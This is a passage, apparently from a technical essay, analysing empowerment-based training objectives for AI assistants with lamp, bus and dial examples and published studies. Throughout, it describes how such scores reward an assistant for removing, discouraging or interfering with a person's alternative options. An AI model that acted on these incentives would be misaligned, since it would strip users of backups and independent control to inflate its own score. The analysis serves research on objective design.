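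Limited effort has the same effect in the earlier example of levers, where the person had 30 units of effort to divide between them. Say the person's own lever controls temperature, and the assistant provides a second lever. If the second lever controls humidity, removing the person's own lever raises the assistant's score from 1.52 to 2.48 bits. If both control temperature, removing it raises the score from 0.49 to 2.48 bits. The gain is largest when the levers overlap most, but the score rises even when they control different quantities. People have limited hands, time and attention, so many of the channels they use are probably substitutes to some degree, and true complements are the exception.

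The same pattern holds for unreliable channels, provided that the person uses one route at a time and that doing nothing is certain to leave things as they are. A channel with capacity C offers effectively 2ᶜ outcomes. If the assistant offers M effective outcomes and the alternatives offer N, the person has at most M + N − 1 with both routes. When M and N are both above 1, this is less than M × N, so E(A, B) is less than E(A) + E(B), and eliminating the alternatives raises the assistant's score.

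The limit of M + N − 1 follows from the divergence test for capacity. Each channel has a distribution of outcomes, Q*, from which none of its options diverges by more than C bits. We multiply the assistant's Q* by M and the alternatives' Q* by N, then keep the larger number for each outcome. No option from either channel diverges from this combined list by more than 0 bits. The entries in the two scaled lists add up to M + N, and the entry for the present state is at least 1 in both, because doing nothing is an option in each channel. Keeping only the larger number removes at least 1 from the sum, leaving at most M + N − 1. Dividing the combined list by its total turns it into a distribution and adds the logarithm of the total to every divergence. So no option diverges from this distribution by more than log₂(M + N − 1), and the capacity cannot be higher than that.

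### Shared information becomes the assistant's

Conditional mutual information, written I(A; S | B), measures how much A reveals about S to an onlooker who already knows B. Let A be what the person asks the assistant for, B what they do with their alternatives and S the outcome. A standard identity, the chain rule, gives

I(A; S | B) = I(A, B; S) − I(B; S).

The right-hand side has the same form as the score: what both channels carry, minus what the alternatives carry alone.

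Suppose the person sets the switches and also asks the assistant for the same arrangement, choosing each of the eight equally often. The request alone would reveal all 3 bits to an onlooker. But an onlooker who has already watched the switches learns nothing more from the request, so I(A; S | B) is 0 and the subtraction credits the assistant with none of those bits. Once the switches are removed, only the request reveals the arrangement, and I(A; S | B) rises to 3 bits. The person's actions carry as much information about the lamps as before, but all of it now counts as the assistant's contribution.

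The same division applies to the bus and the car. The car alone is worth 3 bits. While the bus runs, the score counts only 0.74 of these as the assistant's contribution, because the other 2.26 overlap with what the bus provides. Cancelling the bus pass adds those 2.26 bits to the score.

The score differs from conditional information because it finds the best way of choosing actions separately for each of its two terms. Suppose the person picks each of the ten outcomes equally often and uses the car only for the four places that the bus cannot reach. They leave the bus idle half the time, either because they have asked for the car or because they are staying at home. An onlooker who sees the bus idle can then work out from the request, or its absence, which of five outcomes will follow, which is worth 2.32 bits. The average over all occasions is 1.16 bits, compared with a score of 0.74. The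 score is lower because its reference term assumes that a person without the car would choose evenly among the remaining outcomes, and so use the bus more often.

### Averaging over orders of arrival

The marginal-contribution score treats the assistant as if it arrived after all the alternatives were in place, which can look unfair. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so a with-and-without comparison gives neither any credit. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* makes a similar complaint about three COVID-19 vaccines approved in late 2020. Each seems to add very little given the other two, even though the three together were valuable.

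Both recommend the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. As *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) explains it, the players join a game one at a time in a random order. Each player's value is the average amount by which their arrival raises the total:

Shapley value of i = average over all orders of [v(those before i, and i) − v(those before i)],

where v is the total that a group can produce. The values of all the players always add up to the total for the whole group, and players who make identical contributions get equal values. Newton and Leibniz would get half the credit each.

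In the lamp room, let the players be the assistant and the switches, and let v be the person's capacity. The assistant adds 3 bits if it arrives first and 0 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.5 bits. After it removes the switches, it adds 3 bits in either order, so its value doubles to 3 bits. In the car and bus example, its value rises from (3 + 0.74)/2 = 1.87 bits to 3 bits.

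So averaging over orders only halves the reward for elimination. In general, when one assistant faces one set of alternatives, eliminating them raises the assistant's Shapley value by half of E(A) + E(B) − E(A, B), which is positive under the same condition as before.

With several interchangeable alternatives, it can even create a reward where the marginal-contribution score has none. Suppose the person can control the lamps through the assistant, the switches, a rival company's product or a helpful neighbour, and each of these gives the full 3 bits. As the three alternatives disappear one after another, the scores are:

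| Alternatives left | Marginal-contribution score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0 | 0.75 |
| Two | 0 | 1 |
| One | 0 | 1.5 |
| None | 3 | 3 |

An assistant scored by its marginal contribution gains nothing until the last alternative is gone, although one that plans ahead could still remove all three to raise its score. If it is scored by the Shapley value, each removal raises its score immediately. Sempere's example of job applicants shows the same pattern. A post at an organisation produces 100 units of value whoever fills it. Each qualified applicant has a Shapley value of 8.33 when there are three of them, 16.67 when there are two and 50 when there is one.

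The total can fall at the same time. In a comment on the vaccine essay, Vasco Grilo calculates that if N groups each have a chance p of achieving something worth V, each group's Shapley value, ignoring costs, is V × (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)/N. If p is one half, going from three groups to one raises the value per group from 0.29V to 0.5V but lowers the chance that anyone succeeds from 87.5% to 50%. Grilo adds that N is the actual number of players, not something to choose. That assumption is reasonable for dividing credit among vaccine makers, but it fails for an assistant that can lower N by canceling a bus pass.

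### What economists know about excluding a rival

Businesses face the same incentive. Brandenburger and Nalebuff's *The Added-Value Theory of Business* defines a player's added value as the total value created with that player in the game minus the total created without them, or "what others will lose if you go away". This is the marginal-contribution score with money in place of bits. Laptops need strong, light glass, so glass has an enormous added value. But several firms make it, and computer makers could easily buy from another, so any one firm's added value tends to be pennies. So if a glass maker's rivals all closed, its added value would be enormous even if its glass were no better.

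They also connect added value to negotiation. In a two-player game, the first player's added value equals the total minus the second player's best alternative to an agreement, or what the second player would fall back on if talks failed. The person's unassisted empowerment is such a fallback. Weakening the other side's fallback is a well-known way to gain in bargaining, and the formula rewards the assistant for doing this to the person it is supposed to help.

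Brandenburger and Stuart show in *Value-Based Business Strategy* that, under certain conditions, a firm can capture no more than its added value, and that a positive added value depends on asymmetries between it and other firms. A firm can create an asymmetry by getting better or by making its rivals worse.

*Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining* (Segal, 2003) directly studies exclusion in games where players receive the Shapley value or another average over orders of arrival. Exclusion gives one player the right to keep another's resource out of use, but not the right to use it. According to a 2000 version of the paper, an exclusive contract is profitable when the excluded player is complementary to the remaining players in the excluder's absence. In the lamp room, this condition means that the person and the rival can do something together without the assistant,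 which makes the rival a useful alternative.

The lamp room works as an example if the person also counts as a player. Full control of the lamps is worth 3 units and requires the person and at least one of two providers, the assistant or its rival. The person adds 3 units unless they arrive first, which happens in a third of the possible arrival orders, so their Shapley value is 2. The assistant adds 3 units only if it arrives after the person and before the rival, which happens in one order in six, so its value is half a unit. The rival's value is the same. If the assistant excludes the rival, the person and the assistant need each other, and each gets 1.5 units.

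The total is still 3 units, but the person has lost half a unit. The two providers' combined share has risen from 1 unit to 1.5, so the assistant could pay the rival more than the rival lost and still gain. A merger would also raise the providers' share to 1.5 units. Segal's 2003 paper finds that two players gain by combining their resources under one player's control when the other players reduce the complementarity between those two. The person reduces it here, because the providers can do nothing without the person, separately or together, but with the person present, either provider makes the other unnecessary.

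The analogy has limits because Segal's players bargain over money, while an empowerment score is only used in an assistant's training. An assistant may also be unable to exclude anyone, or its designer may forbid it to. But the incentive to exclude others does not depend on money or ill will. It follows from calculating a player's share by comparing groups with and without that player, then letting the player change the groups.

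### New abilities also raise the score

The marginal-contribution score also rewards behavior that designers want. If the assistant in the lamp room learns to produce eight more arrangements by dimming the lamps, and the switches stay in place, the person's total rises from 3 to 4 bits. The reference term stays at 3, so the score rises from 0 to 1 bit, which is exactly what the person gains. Brandenburger and Nalebuff's glass maker could also raise its added value while all its rivals stayed in business. Making glass even slightly less likely to break would raise that value from pennies to dollars per computer.

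The two ways of raising the score differ in which term moves:

change in score = change in the person's total − change in the reference term.

A new ability raises the total and leaves the reference term unchanged, while eliminating alternatives lowers the reference term and the total stays the same or falls. You can tell which has happened by looking at the two terms separately, but not from the score alone.

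Raising the score by adding options is also much harder, because each extra bit requires doubling the number of outcomes. To earn 3 bits without touching the switches, the assistant would have to raise the number of arrangements from 8 to 64. In the bus pass example, it would have to add 38 new destinations to the existing ten to earn what it gets by cancelling the pass. Removing options usually takes less work than creating them, so when both are possible, elimination is likely to be the easier way to reach a given score.

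The same problem can also arise when the assistant adds a new ability. Suppose it installs a fourth lamp. If the lamp comes with a wall switch, the person has 4 bits with the assistant and 4 without it, so the score stays at 0. If the assistant leaves out the switch and controls the lamp itself, the reference term stays at 3 bits and the score rises to 1. The person gains the same extra bit of control in both cases, but the score rises only if they have to ask the assistant to turn the lamp on or off.

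## Scores that favour control through a single channel

A marginal-contribution score compares a person's control with and without the assistant. A designer might instead score the control that passes through the assistant, on the theory that people get more from an assistant they use for more things. But "control through the assistant" can mean several quantities:

- the capacity of the assistant's channel, taken alone
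- that capacity as a share of the person's total capacity
- the information the person actually sends through the assistant
- the share of a limited budget, such as money or attention, that goes to the assistant

In the lamp room, the capacity of the assistant's channel is 3 bits with or without the switches, because the calculation does not include them. It stays at 3 bits even when the person loses something the assistant cannot replace, such as the switch for the fourth lamp. Eliminating any of the person's other options leaves this score unchanged, as long as the assistant's own channel is unaffected.

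Dividing the assistant's capacity by the total gives a score that can reward removing the switches. In the four-lamp room the assistant's share is 3 bits out of 4, or 75%, and removing the switches raises it to 100%. In the three-lamp room the share is 100% from the start, because the assistant can do everything the switches can. Removing the switches doesn't change the assistant's own capacity, so the share rises exactly when the total falls. The share therefore rewards eliminating an alternative in exactly the cases where plain capacity protects it, which are those where the alternative adds to the total. Even the assistant that obeys only half of requests, whose channel is worth 0.78 bits, can raise its share from 26% to 100% by removing a perfect set of switches.

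A score based on use is a form of realised information, and it also rewards elimination in the three-lamp room. Suppose the person resets the lamps every evening, choosing each arrangement equally often, and asks the assistant to do it 40% of the time, using the switches otherwise. If each channel gets credit for the information it carries, the assistant gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 bits per evening. Without the switches, every change goes through the assistant and it gets 3 bits, although the person's actions carry 3 bits in both cases. The assistant could also raise its credit to 2.7 bits by making the switches so stiff that the person used them only one evening in ten, and no channel would have lost any capacity.

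| What the score counts | With switches | Without switches |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the assistant's channel | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Share of total capacity, three lamps | 100% | 100% |
| Share of total capacity, four lamps | 75% | 100% |
| Information sent through the assistant | 1.2 bits | 3 bits |

(These figures, and those below for dials, panels and combined controls, are worked here unless the text credits a source.)

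### Influence between a person and a machine

Some published objectives include a term for influence between the person and the machine. Salge and Polani propose that a robot keep three quantities high. Human empowerment measures how much the person's actions can affect what the person senses, and robot empowerment measures the same for the robot. Human-to-robot transfer empowerment measures how much the person's actions can affect what the robot senses.

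They added the transfer term because a robot guided by the other two might drift away from the person it is meant to serve. In one of their simulations, the robot shuts down if the person comes too close, so the person can stop it by walking towards it. Transfer empowerment is therefore higher when the robot is in a ring around the person, where the person's next step can decide whether it keeps running. In another, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see them, so transfer empowerment is high wherever the robot has a clear view of the person.

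The assessment of this term depends on what the robot can sense. If the assistant in the lamp room senses only spoken requests, the term is 3 bits with or without switches, and losing a fourth lamp does not change it. If the robot and the person both sense everything, the term equals human empowerment, as Salge and Polani point out, so the assessment is the same as for plain capacity.

The transfer term can also reward an exchange that leaves the person worse off. Salge and Polani expect a bit of human empowerment to be worth more than a bit of transfer empowerment, so this example gives human empowerment double weight. The assistant replaces the fourth lamp's switch with a panel of 64 buttons. It registers all of them, but only eight change the lamps. Human empowerment falls from 4 bits to 3, which lowers the combined score by 2 points, while transfer empowerment rises from 3 bits to 6,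 which raises it by 3. The score therefore rises by 1 point, although the person has lost control of a lamp and 56 of the new buttons do nothing.

In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, combined similar terms to steer a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game. The companion picks the action with the highest expected value of

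0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.2 × companion's empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment.

The transfer term runs in the opposite direction, from the companion's actions to what the player senses, and keeps the companion close enough to help. A companion that considered only its own empowerment would avoid narrow corridors, where it has few moves, and would lose the player. With a weight of at least 0.3 on the transfer term, it follows the player.

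The direction matters in the lamp room. Suppose the assistant sets the lamps, and half the time the person then resets them with the switches in a way the assistant cannot predict. Because those changes are noise to the assistant, its influence on what the person sees is only 0.78 bits. Removing the switches raises it to 3 bits. If the assistant can see the lamps, its own empowerment rises by the same amount.

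| Term | Whose actions | Whose sensors | With switches | Without switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | Person | Person | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Human-to-robot transfer | Person | Assistant, hearing requests only | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Robot-to-human transfer | Assistant | Person | 0.78 bits | 3 bits |
| Robot empowerment | Assistant | Assistant, seeing the lamps | 0.78 bits | 3 bits |

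At the game's weight of 0.3, the gain in robot-to-human transfer is worth 0.67 points. Losing a fourth lamp would lower the person's empowerment by 1 bit, or 0.5 points, so the coupled score would also reward removing the switches in the four-lamp room. This calculation leaves out the assistant's own empowerment, which would add to the reward if the assistant could see the lamps.

Salge and Polani warn that control over a shared variable is limited, so if one agent has full control, the other has none. This is one reason they prefer the human-to-robot direction, which gives the robot no incentive to take control away from the human. However, their robot-empowerment term still creates that incentive, and they propose combining the three terms in a weighted sum, so the outcome depends on the weights.

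*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) gives another reason to doubt that influence over a person is a sign of help. It turns the companion into an enemy by changing the weight on the player's empowerment to −0.5, but keeps the weight on transfer positive, at 0.1, because an enemy also has to stay within reach of the player.

### Dividing a limited budget

Water-filling, the method used for the earlier lever figures, finds how to divide a limited budget, such as money or attention, to get the highest capacity.

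Say two of the lamps can be dimmed. The person sets one through the assistant and the other with a dial on the wall. Neither is exact: random errors have a variance of 1 for the assistant and 4 for the dial. A channel with noise N that receives P units of the budget carries

½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits.

The first unit spent on the assistant's channel buys 0.5 bits, and the first unit spent on the dial buys 0.16. Each further unit buys less than the one before, so at some point it becomes worthwhile to start on the dial. Lecture notes from MIT find that point with calculus. The gain from a little more spending is proportional to 1/(P + N), and the best division makes this gain equal for every channel in use. P + N must then be the same for all of them. Calling that common value the level,

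P = level − N, or 0 if N is higher than the level.

The name comes from picturing the budget as water poured into a tank with an uneven floor. The floor's height under each channel represents that channel's noise. The water settles at one level, and any channel whose floor is above that level gets none of the budget.

LNTwww's *Exercise 4.7Z*, from an online course in communications engineering, uses these noise levels with budgets of 3, 10 and 100. The row for a budget of 5 follows from the same rule.

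| Budget | Assistant (noise 1) | Dial (noise 4) | Capacity | Capacity with an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 bits | 0.89 bits |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.32 bits | 1.25 bits |
| 10 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 1.91 bits | 1.88 bits |
| 100 | 51.5 | 48.5 | 4.714 bits | 4.713 bits |

The dial gets nothing until the budget passes 3 units, the difference between the two noise levels. People with small budgets therefore end up with one channel, while people with large budgets keep both. With an even split, the person with the smallest budget would lose only 0.11 bits, but capacity includes that loss and adds nothing for having a second channel.

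How much this matters depends on what the budget represents. If it is attention, the person can return to the dial tomorrow, although an unpractised skill tends to fade. If it is money, a cancelled service may still be available next year or have closed for lack of customers. If it is upkeep, a channel that gets none eventually breaks, so dividing upkeep to maximise this month's capacity can eliminate an alternative without anyone deciding to remove it.

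*A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses water-filling in a controller for a simulated hopping robot. The robot gets up after a fall without being told to, then settles into a crouch, where it has more control than when standing straight.

In most such controllers, the division is only part of the calculation and doesn't deprive any channel of resources. Salge and Polani give the example of an agent that prefers to stand near a cliff because it could jump, even though it has no inclination to. Chung and colleagues tie the calculation more closely to behaviour by using the same distribution of actions to estimate empowerment and to choose movements. If an assistant managed the person's spending or repairs and followed the division, the division would have real effects.

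Capacity under a fixed budget still never rises when a channel is removed. Removing the dial changes nothing with a budget of 3 units and lowers capacity from 1.32 bits to 1.29 with a budget of 5. This protection is weak, and it assumes that an idle channel costs nothing to keep. Suppose the dial has a standing cost of 1 unit, perhaps for a service contract. With a budget of 5 units, keeping the dial leaves 4 units to spend, which give 1.17 bits. Removing it leaves all 5 units for the assistant's channel, which gives 1.29 bits. At this budget, plain capacity rewards removing the dial whenever the standing cost is more than about 0.2 units, or 4% of the budget.

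A score based on the assistant's share of the budget gives a stronger incentive. While both channels are in use, the assistant receives

(budget + dial's noise − assistant's noise) / 2.

Adding one unit of noise to the dial therefore raises the assistant's share exactly as much as removing one unit from the assistant. With a budget of 5, the assistant starts with 80%. Removing all of the assistant's noise, which is only one unit, would raise its share to 90%. Increasing the dial's noise from 4 to 6 would raise it to 100%.

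The assistant can add noise to the dial without touching it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* treats other agents' actions as noise in each agent's own channel. Suppose the dial and the assistant each have a noise variance of 1, so that a budget of 3 splits evenly between them and gives the person a capacity of 1.32 bits. The assistant then starts adjusting the dial's lamp unasked, which adds a variance of 3 and raises the dial's noise to 4. The best allocation now gives the assistant 100% of the budget, up from 50%, but the person's capacity has fallen to 1 bit. A score based on the assistant's share of the budget would therefore reward this interference, while one based on capacity would discourage it.

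### Channels that exclude each other

A standing cost makes it harder to keep two channels. When keeping both is impossible, the assistant has to choose which one the person gets. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved in November 2026 that an assistant maximising plain capacity can then choose a channel that is useless to the person.

In their example, a person stands in a hub with four rooms leading off it. The person's goal might be to reach any one of these rooms. There is also a board with seven toggles, which serve no goal. At each of three steps, the person can try to enter a room, flip one toggle or wait. The robot can enable the doors or the board, but not both.

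If the robot enables the board, the person can make one of seven flips or do nothing at each step, which gives eight distinguishable moves. Trying a door counts as doing nothing, because the doors don't respond. Three steps give 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. If the robot enables the doors, only 13 histories are possible, or 3.70 bits, as in the earlier example of four goals and three steps.

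| What the robot enables | Capacity | Goals the person can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Board of seven toggles | 9 bits | None |
| Doors to four rooms | 3.70 bits | All four |

A robot that maximises capacity enables the board, which leads by 5.30 bits in this example. In general, with N goals, m toggles and T steps, the board gives T log₂(m + 1) bits and the doors give log₂(NT + 1). The board gives more bits whenever there are at least N + 1 toggles, and its lead grows without limit as toggles or steps are added.

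The board scores higher even when only final states are counted, though scoring whole histories widens the gap. After three steps, the board can be in any arrangement with at most three toggles flipped. There are 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64 of these, which gives 6 bits. With the doors enabled, the person can end in one of four rooms or the hub, which gives 2.32 bits.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that a person with four possible goals could use the board's toggles to signal which one they have, but this would convey at most 2 bits. The other 7 bits would have no bearing on any goal, and in this example the signal would not open a door anyway. More broadly, they explain that human goals are few and coarse compared with the number of things in the world that can vary. A capacity score would count control over where each speck of dust lies in a room, though people care only whether the room is clean.

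This result is consistent with the proof that removing an option never raises capacity, because that proof compares a set of options with a smaller set taken from it. Here neither set contains the other, since enabling either the board or the doors disables the other. The proof would apply if the robot could enable everything at once, with the episode still ending when the person enters a room. The person would then have 804 possible histories, or 9.65 bits. Removing the doors would lower this to 9 bits, and removing the board would lower it to 3.70 bits.

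In the combined figure, all four doors together add only 0.65 bits to the board, so the score gives a robot little reason to keep them when both channels are available. A robot would trade them for two more toggles if it could, because nine toggles alone give 9.97 bits.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues built the example to be extreme, and few real interfaces would block every goal a person has. They argue, however, that it applies to the goal-free assistance methods of Du, Myers and their colleagues whenever the things a person can vary outnumber the goals they might hold. In a milder case, a phone might let only one assistant control the house, or a company might offer its assistant on condition that the customer gives up a rival's. If the assistant's channel has more settings than the rival's, plain capacity favours accepting the restriction, even if the rival's settings were the ones the person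 needed.

In cases like these, someone has often chosen to make the channels mutually exclusive. An assistant trained on capacity would have no reason to impose such a rule, since the person's score is highest when both channels work, but its maker might have a commercial reason. Once the rule is in place, the assistant can raise the person's score by removing their alternatives.

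## Scores based on what a person actually does

Few working assistants compute capacity. Most use a cheaper score, based either on how the person behaves or on what would happen if the person acted at random. Several of these scores can rise when an option disappears, which capacity never does if everything else stays fixed. (The figures for buttons, doors, cupboards and faulty switches are worked here from the published definitions.)

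### Why capacity is hard to compute

To compute capacity, you need a table giving the probability of every outcome for every sequence of actions, and then you have to search for the best way of choosing among the sequences. The lunar lander in Du and colleagues' study has six possible actions at each step, so a table for ten steps must cover 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, sequences. The standard Blahut-Arimoto algorithm can compute capacity when the table is small. Du and colleagues explain that it does not scale to large sets of states or actions, or to long horizons, and that the available approximations are still too slow for an assistant that learns while a person is using it.

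Another problem is that capacity depends on what would happen under the best possible way of choosing actions, which the person may never have tried. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, point out that an assistant cannot estimate capacity by watching. The assistant would have to know every action open to the person and have a simulator to try them in.

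These obstacles have persisted, and in October 2026 Ji and colleagues knew of no earlier work that maximises capacity at scale in high-dimensional, continuous settings. Many methods do maximise realised information in those settings. Ji and colleagues call capacity "potential empowerment" and realised information "effective empowerment", and note that recent papers do not always distinguish the two.

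### The spread of end states

Du and colleagues replace capacity with a measure of how widely a person's possible futures are spread. They simulate random actions from the current state for a fixed number of steps and record the final state as a list of numbers. They repeat this many times and take the variance of the final states, which is their average squared distance from the mean. The calculation is fast, but it assumes that noise in the world is small and about the same everywhere.

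Du and colleagues also tested a simpler count in a small grid, where heavy blocks trap a simulated person and the assistant can move the blocks. They ran 1,000 random trajectories and took the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. When the person started in a corner, the assistant using this count succeeded in all 100 trials, after 5.2 steps on average. The assistant using the variance succeeded in 99%, after 8.8 steps. Du and colleagues explain that the variance is less accurate and occasionally leads the assistant to block the goal.

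Duplicate buttons cause a further problem for the variance. Suppose a panel has four buttons, three of which turn a lamp off and one of which turns it on. A person who presses buttons at random leaves the lamp on a quarter of the time, so the lamp's entropy is 0.81 bits. Each button's effect is certain, so the button presses also carry 0.81 bits of information about the lamp. If off is 0 and on is 1, the variance is ¼ × ¾, or about 0.19.

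If two of the three "off" buttons are deleted, the lamp ends up on half the time, so the information rises to 1 bit and the variance to 0.25, even though the person can do nothing new. Capacity stays at 1 bit, because the best way of choosing buttons doesn't depend on having the duplicates.

One of Du and colleagues' illustrations has the same structure. A robot operates several doors, and opening doors B and C raises the person's empowerment. Also opening door D adds nothing, because D leads to the same place as C. This is correct when empowerment is measured as capacity. But if the person picks an open door at random, opening D makes them twice as likely to end up in C's room as in B's. The information falls from 1 bit to 0.92, and the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.22. Training a robot to increase the variance would therefore reward it for leaving D shut, and for shutting D if somebody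 had left it open.

Counting end states avoids this, since a duplicate door does not change which places the person can reach. It is less reliable when the count comes from a sample. If only one random trajectory in 10,000 reaches some state, a sample of 1,000 will miss that state about nine times in ten. Removing duplicate options that lead to common states would make the rare state appear more often, so the sampled count could rise.

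### The diversity of reachable states

Franzmeyer and colleagues proposed three related scores for an assistant that helps another agent, the leader, without knowing the leader's goals:

- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader might be in after n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, given how the leader behaves.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

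Immediate choice takes the least computation, because it doesn't require predicting what the actions will lead to. It relies on the assumption that no two actions lead to the same state. Franzmeyer and colleagues say that this often holds when an agent is moving around a space but often fails in more complex environments. They still used it in two larger tests and found that it worked well. In a game where two agents must cooperate to collect apples, their assistant did about as well as one trained directly on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, it protected the leader better than the directly trained assistant did.

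The panel of buttons gives a different result for each type of score:

| Score | Four buttons | After deleting two duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Discrete choice | 2 states | 2 states |
| Entropic choice | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |
| Variance of end states | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Immediate choice | 2 bits | 1 bit |

Entropic choice and the variance reward deleting the duplicates, while discrete choice stays the same. Immediate choice penalizes deleting them, but only because it counts every button as a separate outcome, so an assistant could raise it just as well by adding buttons that do nothing.

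Duplicate actions are common in the grids that researchers use. An agent in Franzmeyer and colleagues' grid can move in four directions or stay still. In a corridor, two of the four moves run into a wall, so three of the five actions leave the agent where it is. If the agent acts at random, its entropic choice over one step is 1.37 bits. Deleting the two useless moves would raise this to 1.58 bits. That deletion would be harmless, but taking away a person's spare key can raise the score in the same way, even though the person may need it.

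Entropic choice on its own would reward an assistant for moving at random, since that also makes the future more varied. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore measure the entropy that remains once the assistant's actions are known. When the assistant obeys a request in the lamp room, knowing its actions leaves nothing uncertain, so this version gives no credit for AI-mediated control. If the person uses exact switches half the time and the assistant otherwise, the score is 1.5 bits, and removing the switches lowers it to 0. The formula therefore penalises deleting all the wall switches, even though it rewards deleting one of two identical ones.

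### Information learned from behaviour

Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measure realised information. They compute it from how the actual person and assistant behave, so control through the assistant counts. They say they drop the maximum because they can collect examples of how the person behaves now, but not of how someone making the best possible use of every option would behave.

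The method first records the person and the assistant at work. For each recorded moment, it picks a later state from the same run, choosing near ones more often than distant ones. It then trains three neural networks. The first summarises the situation, the person's action and the assistant's action. The second summarises only the situation and the assistant's action. The third summarises the later state. The training, called contrastive learning, makes the summaries of a moment and its later state more similar, and makes the summaries of moments and later states from different runs less similar.

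Comparing how well the first two summaries match the third gives an estimate of

log₂ [ P(later state | situation, person's action) ÷ P(later state | situation) ],

up to a constant that does not affect what the assistant learns. The ratio is large when the person's action made the later state much more likely. In the lamp room, an obeyed request can raise the chance of its arrangement from 1/8 to 1, so the ratio is 8 and its logarithm is the usual 3 bits. The assistant receives this quantity as its reward, changes its behaviour, and collects new recordings.

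The contrastive method performed much better than the variance in harder tests. When Myers and colleagues added more blocks to Du and colleagues' grid, the variance-trained assistant did worse than one acting at random. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, the assistant trained with the contrastive method averaged 91 points, compared with 69 for a random assistant and 5 for the variance-trained one. All these tests used simulated human players.

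Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) have since applied realised information to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained a coding assistant to write only the text that a programmer would predictably have written anyway. From each example program, they took the longest continuation to which a language model assigned a high enough probability, and trained the assistant to produce that much and then stop. They argue that an action's unpredictability sets an upper limit on the information it can carry, so predictable typing gives the programmer little influence. Eighteen people tried the assistant, and 78% preferred it to a model without this training whose suggestions had a length limit. Participants accepted 8.1% of the assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the other model's.

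### Removing a channel the person uses

Realised information can never exceed capacity, because capacity is the maximum over all the ways the person could behave, including how they actually behave. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this for whole sequences of states. There is usually a gap between the two, which an assistant can narrow by helping the person use their options better or by removing the options they use badly.

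Suppose the lamp room has old switches that work only half the time and otherwise produce one of the seven wrong arrangements at random, while the assistant always produces the arrangement requested. The person wants each arrangement equally often and uses the switches half the time and the assistant the other half. The assistant's channel carries 3 bits and the switches carry 0.60, so realised information averages 1.80 bits. If the assistant removes the switches and the person makes all their requests to it instead, realised information rises to 3 bits, while capacity stays at 3 bits.

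The score's rise reflects a real improvement, because the person now gets the lamp arrangement they want every time, up from 75% of the time. But they have also lost a backup that would still have given them 0.60 bits if the assistant stopped working, and someone who saw only the lamps would not notice that loss.

As with the stiff switches earlier, the assistant can get most of the gain by discouraging the person from using the old switches, without removing them. If the person uses the old switches only one evening in ten, realised information rises to 2.76 bits.

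There is an exact condition for when a removal pays. Let q be the fraction of the time that the person uses the options to be removed. Let K be the information carried by the options that remain when the person uses those, and R the information carried by the removed options when the person uses those. Finally, let J be the information that the outcome gives about which of the two groups the person used. Then

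realised information before removal = J + qR + (1 − q)K.

Afterwards it is K, provided that the person uses the remaining options in the same proportions as before. Removal therefore raises the score when

q(K − R) > J.

With the faulty switches, J is 0 because both channels produce every arrangement equally often, so removing the switches raises the score by ½ × (3 − 0.60), or 1.20 bits. When two channels produce the same mix of outcomes, removing the less accurate one raises the score, however small the difference in accuracy. If the switches were exact, removing them would leave the score at 3 bits, so the assistant would have no incentive either to remove them or to keep them.

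J is larger when the removed options lead to outcomes that the others do not, which gives such options some protection, but it may not be enough. Suppose the old switches also control a fourth lamp, which stays off when the assistant sets the room. The switches still work half the time and otherwise give one of the fifteen wrong arrangements. If they are removed, the person can no longer turn on the fourth lamp, and capacity falls from 3.09 bits to 3, but realised information rises from 2.33 bits to 3.

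This kind of score can reward an assistant for removing even a perfectly reliable option if the person chooses it very often. Say someone chooses among three evening activities, picking a favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Their choices carry 0.57 bits. If the favourite disappears and they divide their evenings equally between the other two, the score rises to 1 bit because their choices are harder to predict, even though their capacity has fallen from 1.58 bits to 1.

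Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant also puts a low value on predictable actions, but this seems harmless. The assistant only offers to do the predictable typing, and the programmer can refuse and type something else. The same scoring would be dangerous in an assistant that could also take options away.

Myers and colleagues defend realised information with a theorem. If the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, every state is reachable and the horizon is long enough, the square root of the score is at most a constant times the reward the person earns on average across those goals. A high score therefore guarantees a minimum average reward, but the score can rise without the reward rising. The person who lost their favourite activity would probably deny that their goals were ever spread evenly. Myers and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that an assistant might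 discourage a family from having a child because they would give up many holiday options. They also warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might exploit the score. Heitzig and Potham's individual power also takes account of human error, but in terms of the chance of reaching a goal.

### Disempower-Grid

The most extensive experiments on what such assistants take away from people concern a bystander. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) built a set of simulated grids called Disempower-Grid. The measure of disempowerment described earlier (influence lost compared with a randomly acting assistant) comes from this work. Each grid contains a user, a bystander and an assistant that tries to help only the user. The two people follow fixed routes towards their goals, and neither loses anything when the other succeeds. In some grids the assistant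 has a body and pushes or pulls boxes next to it, while in others it has no body and can move any box.

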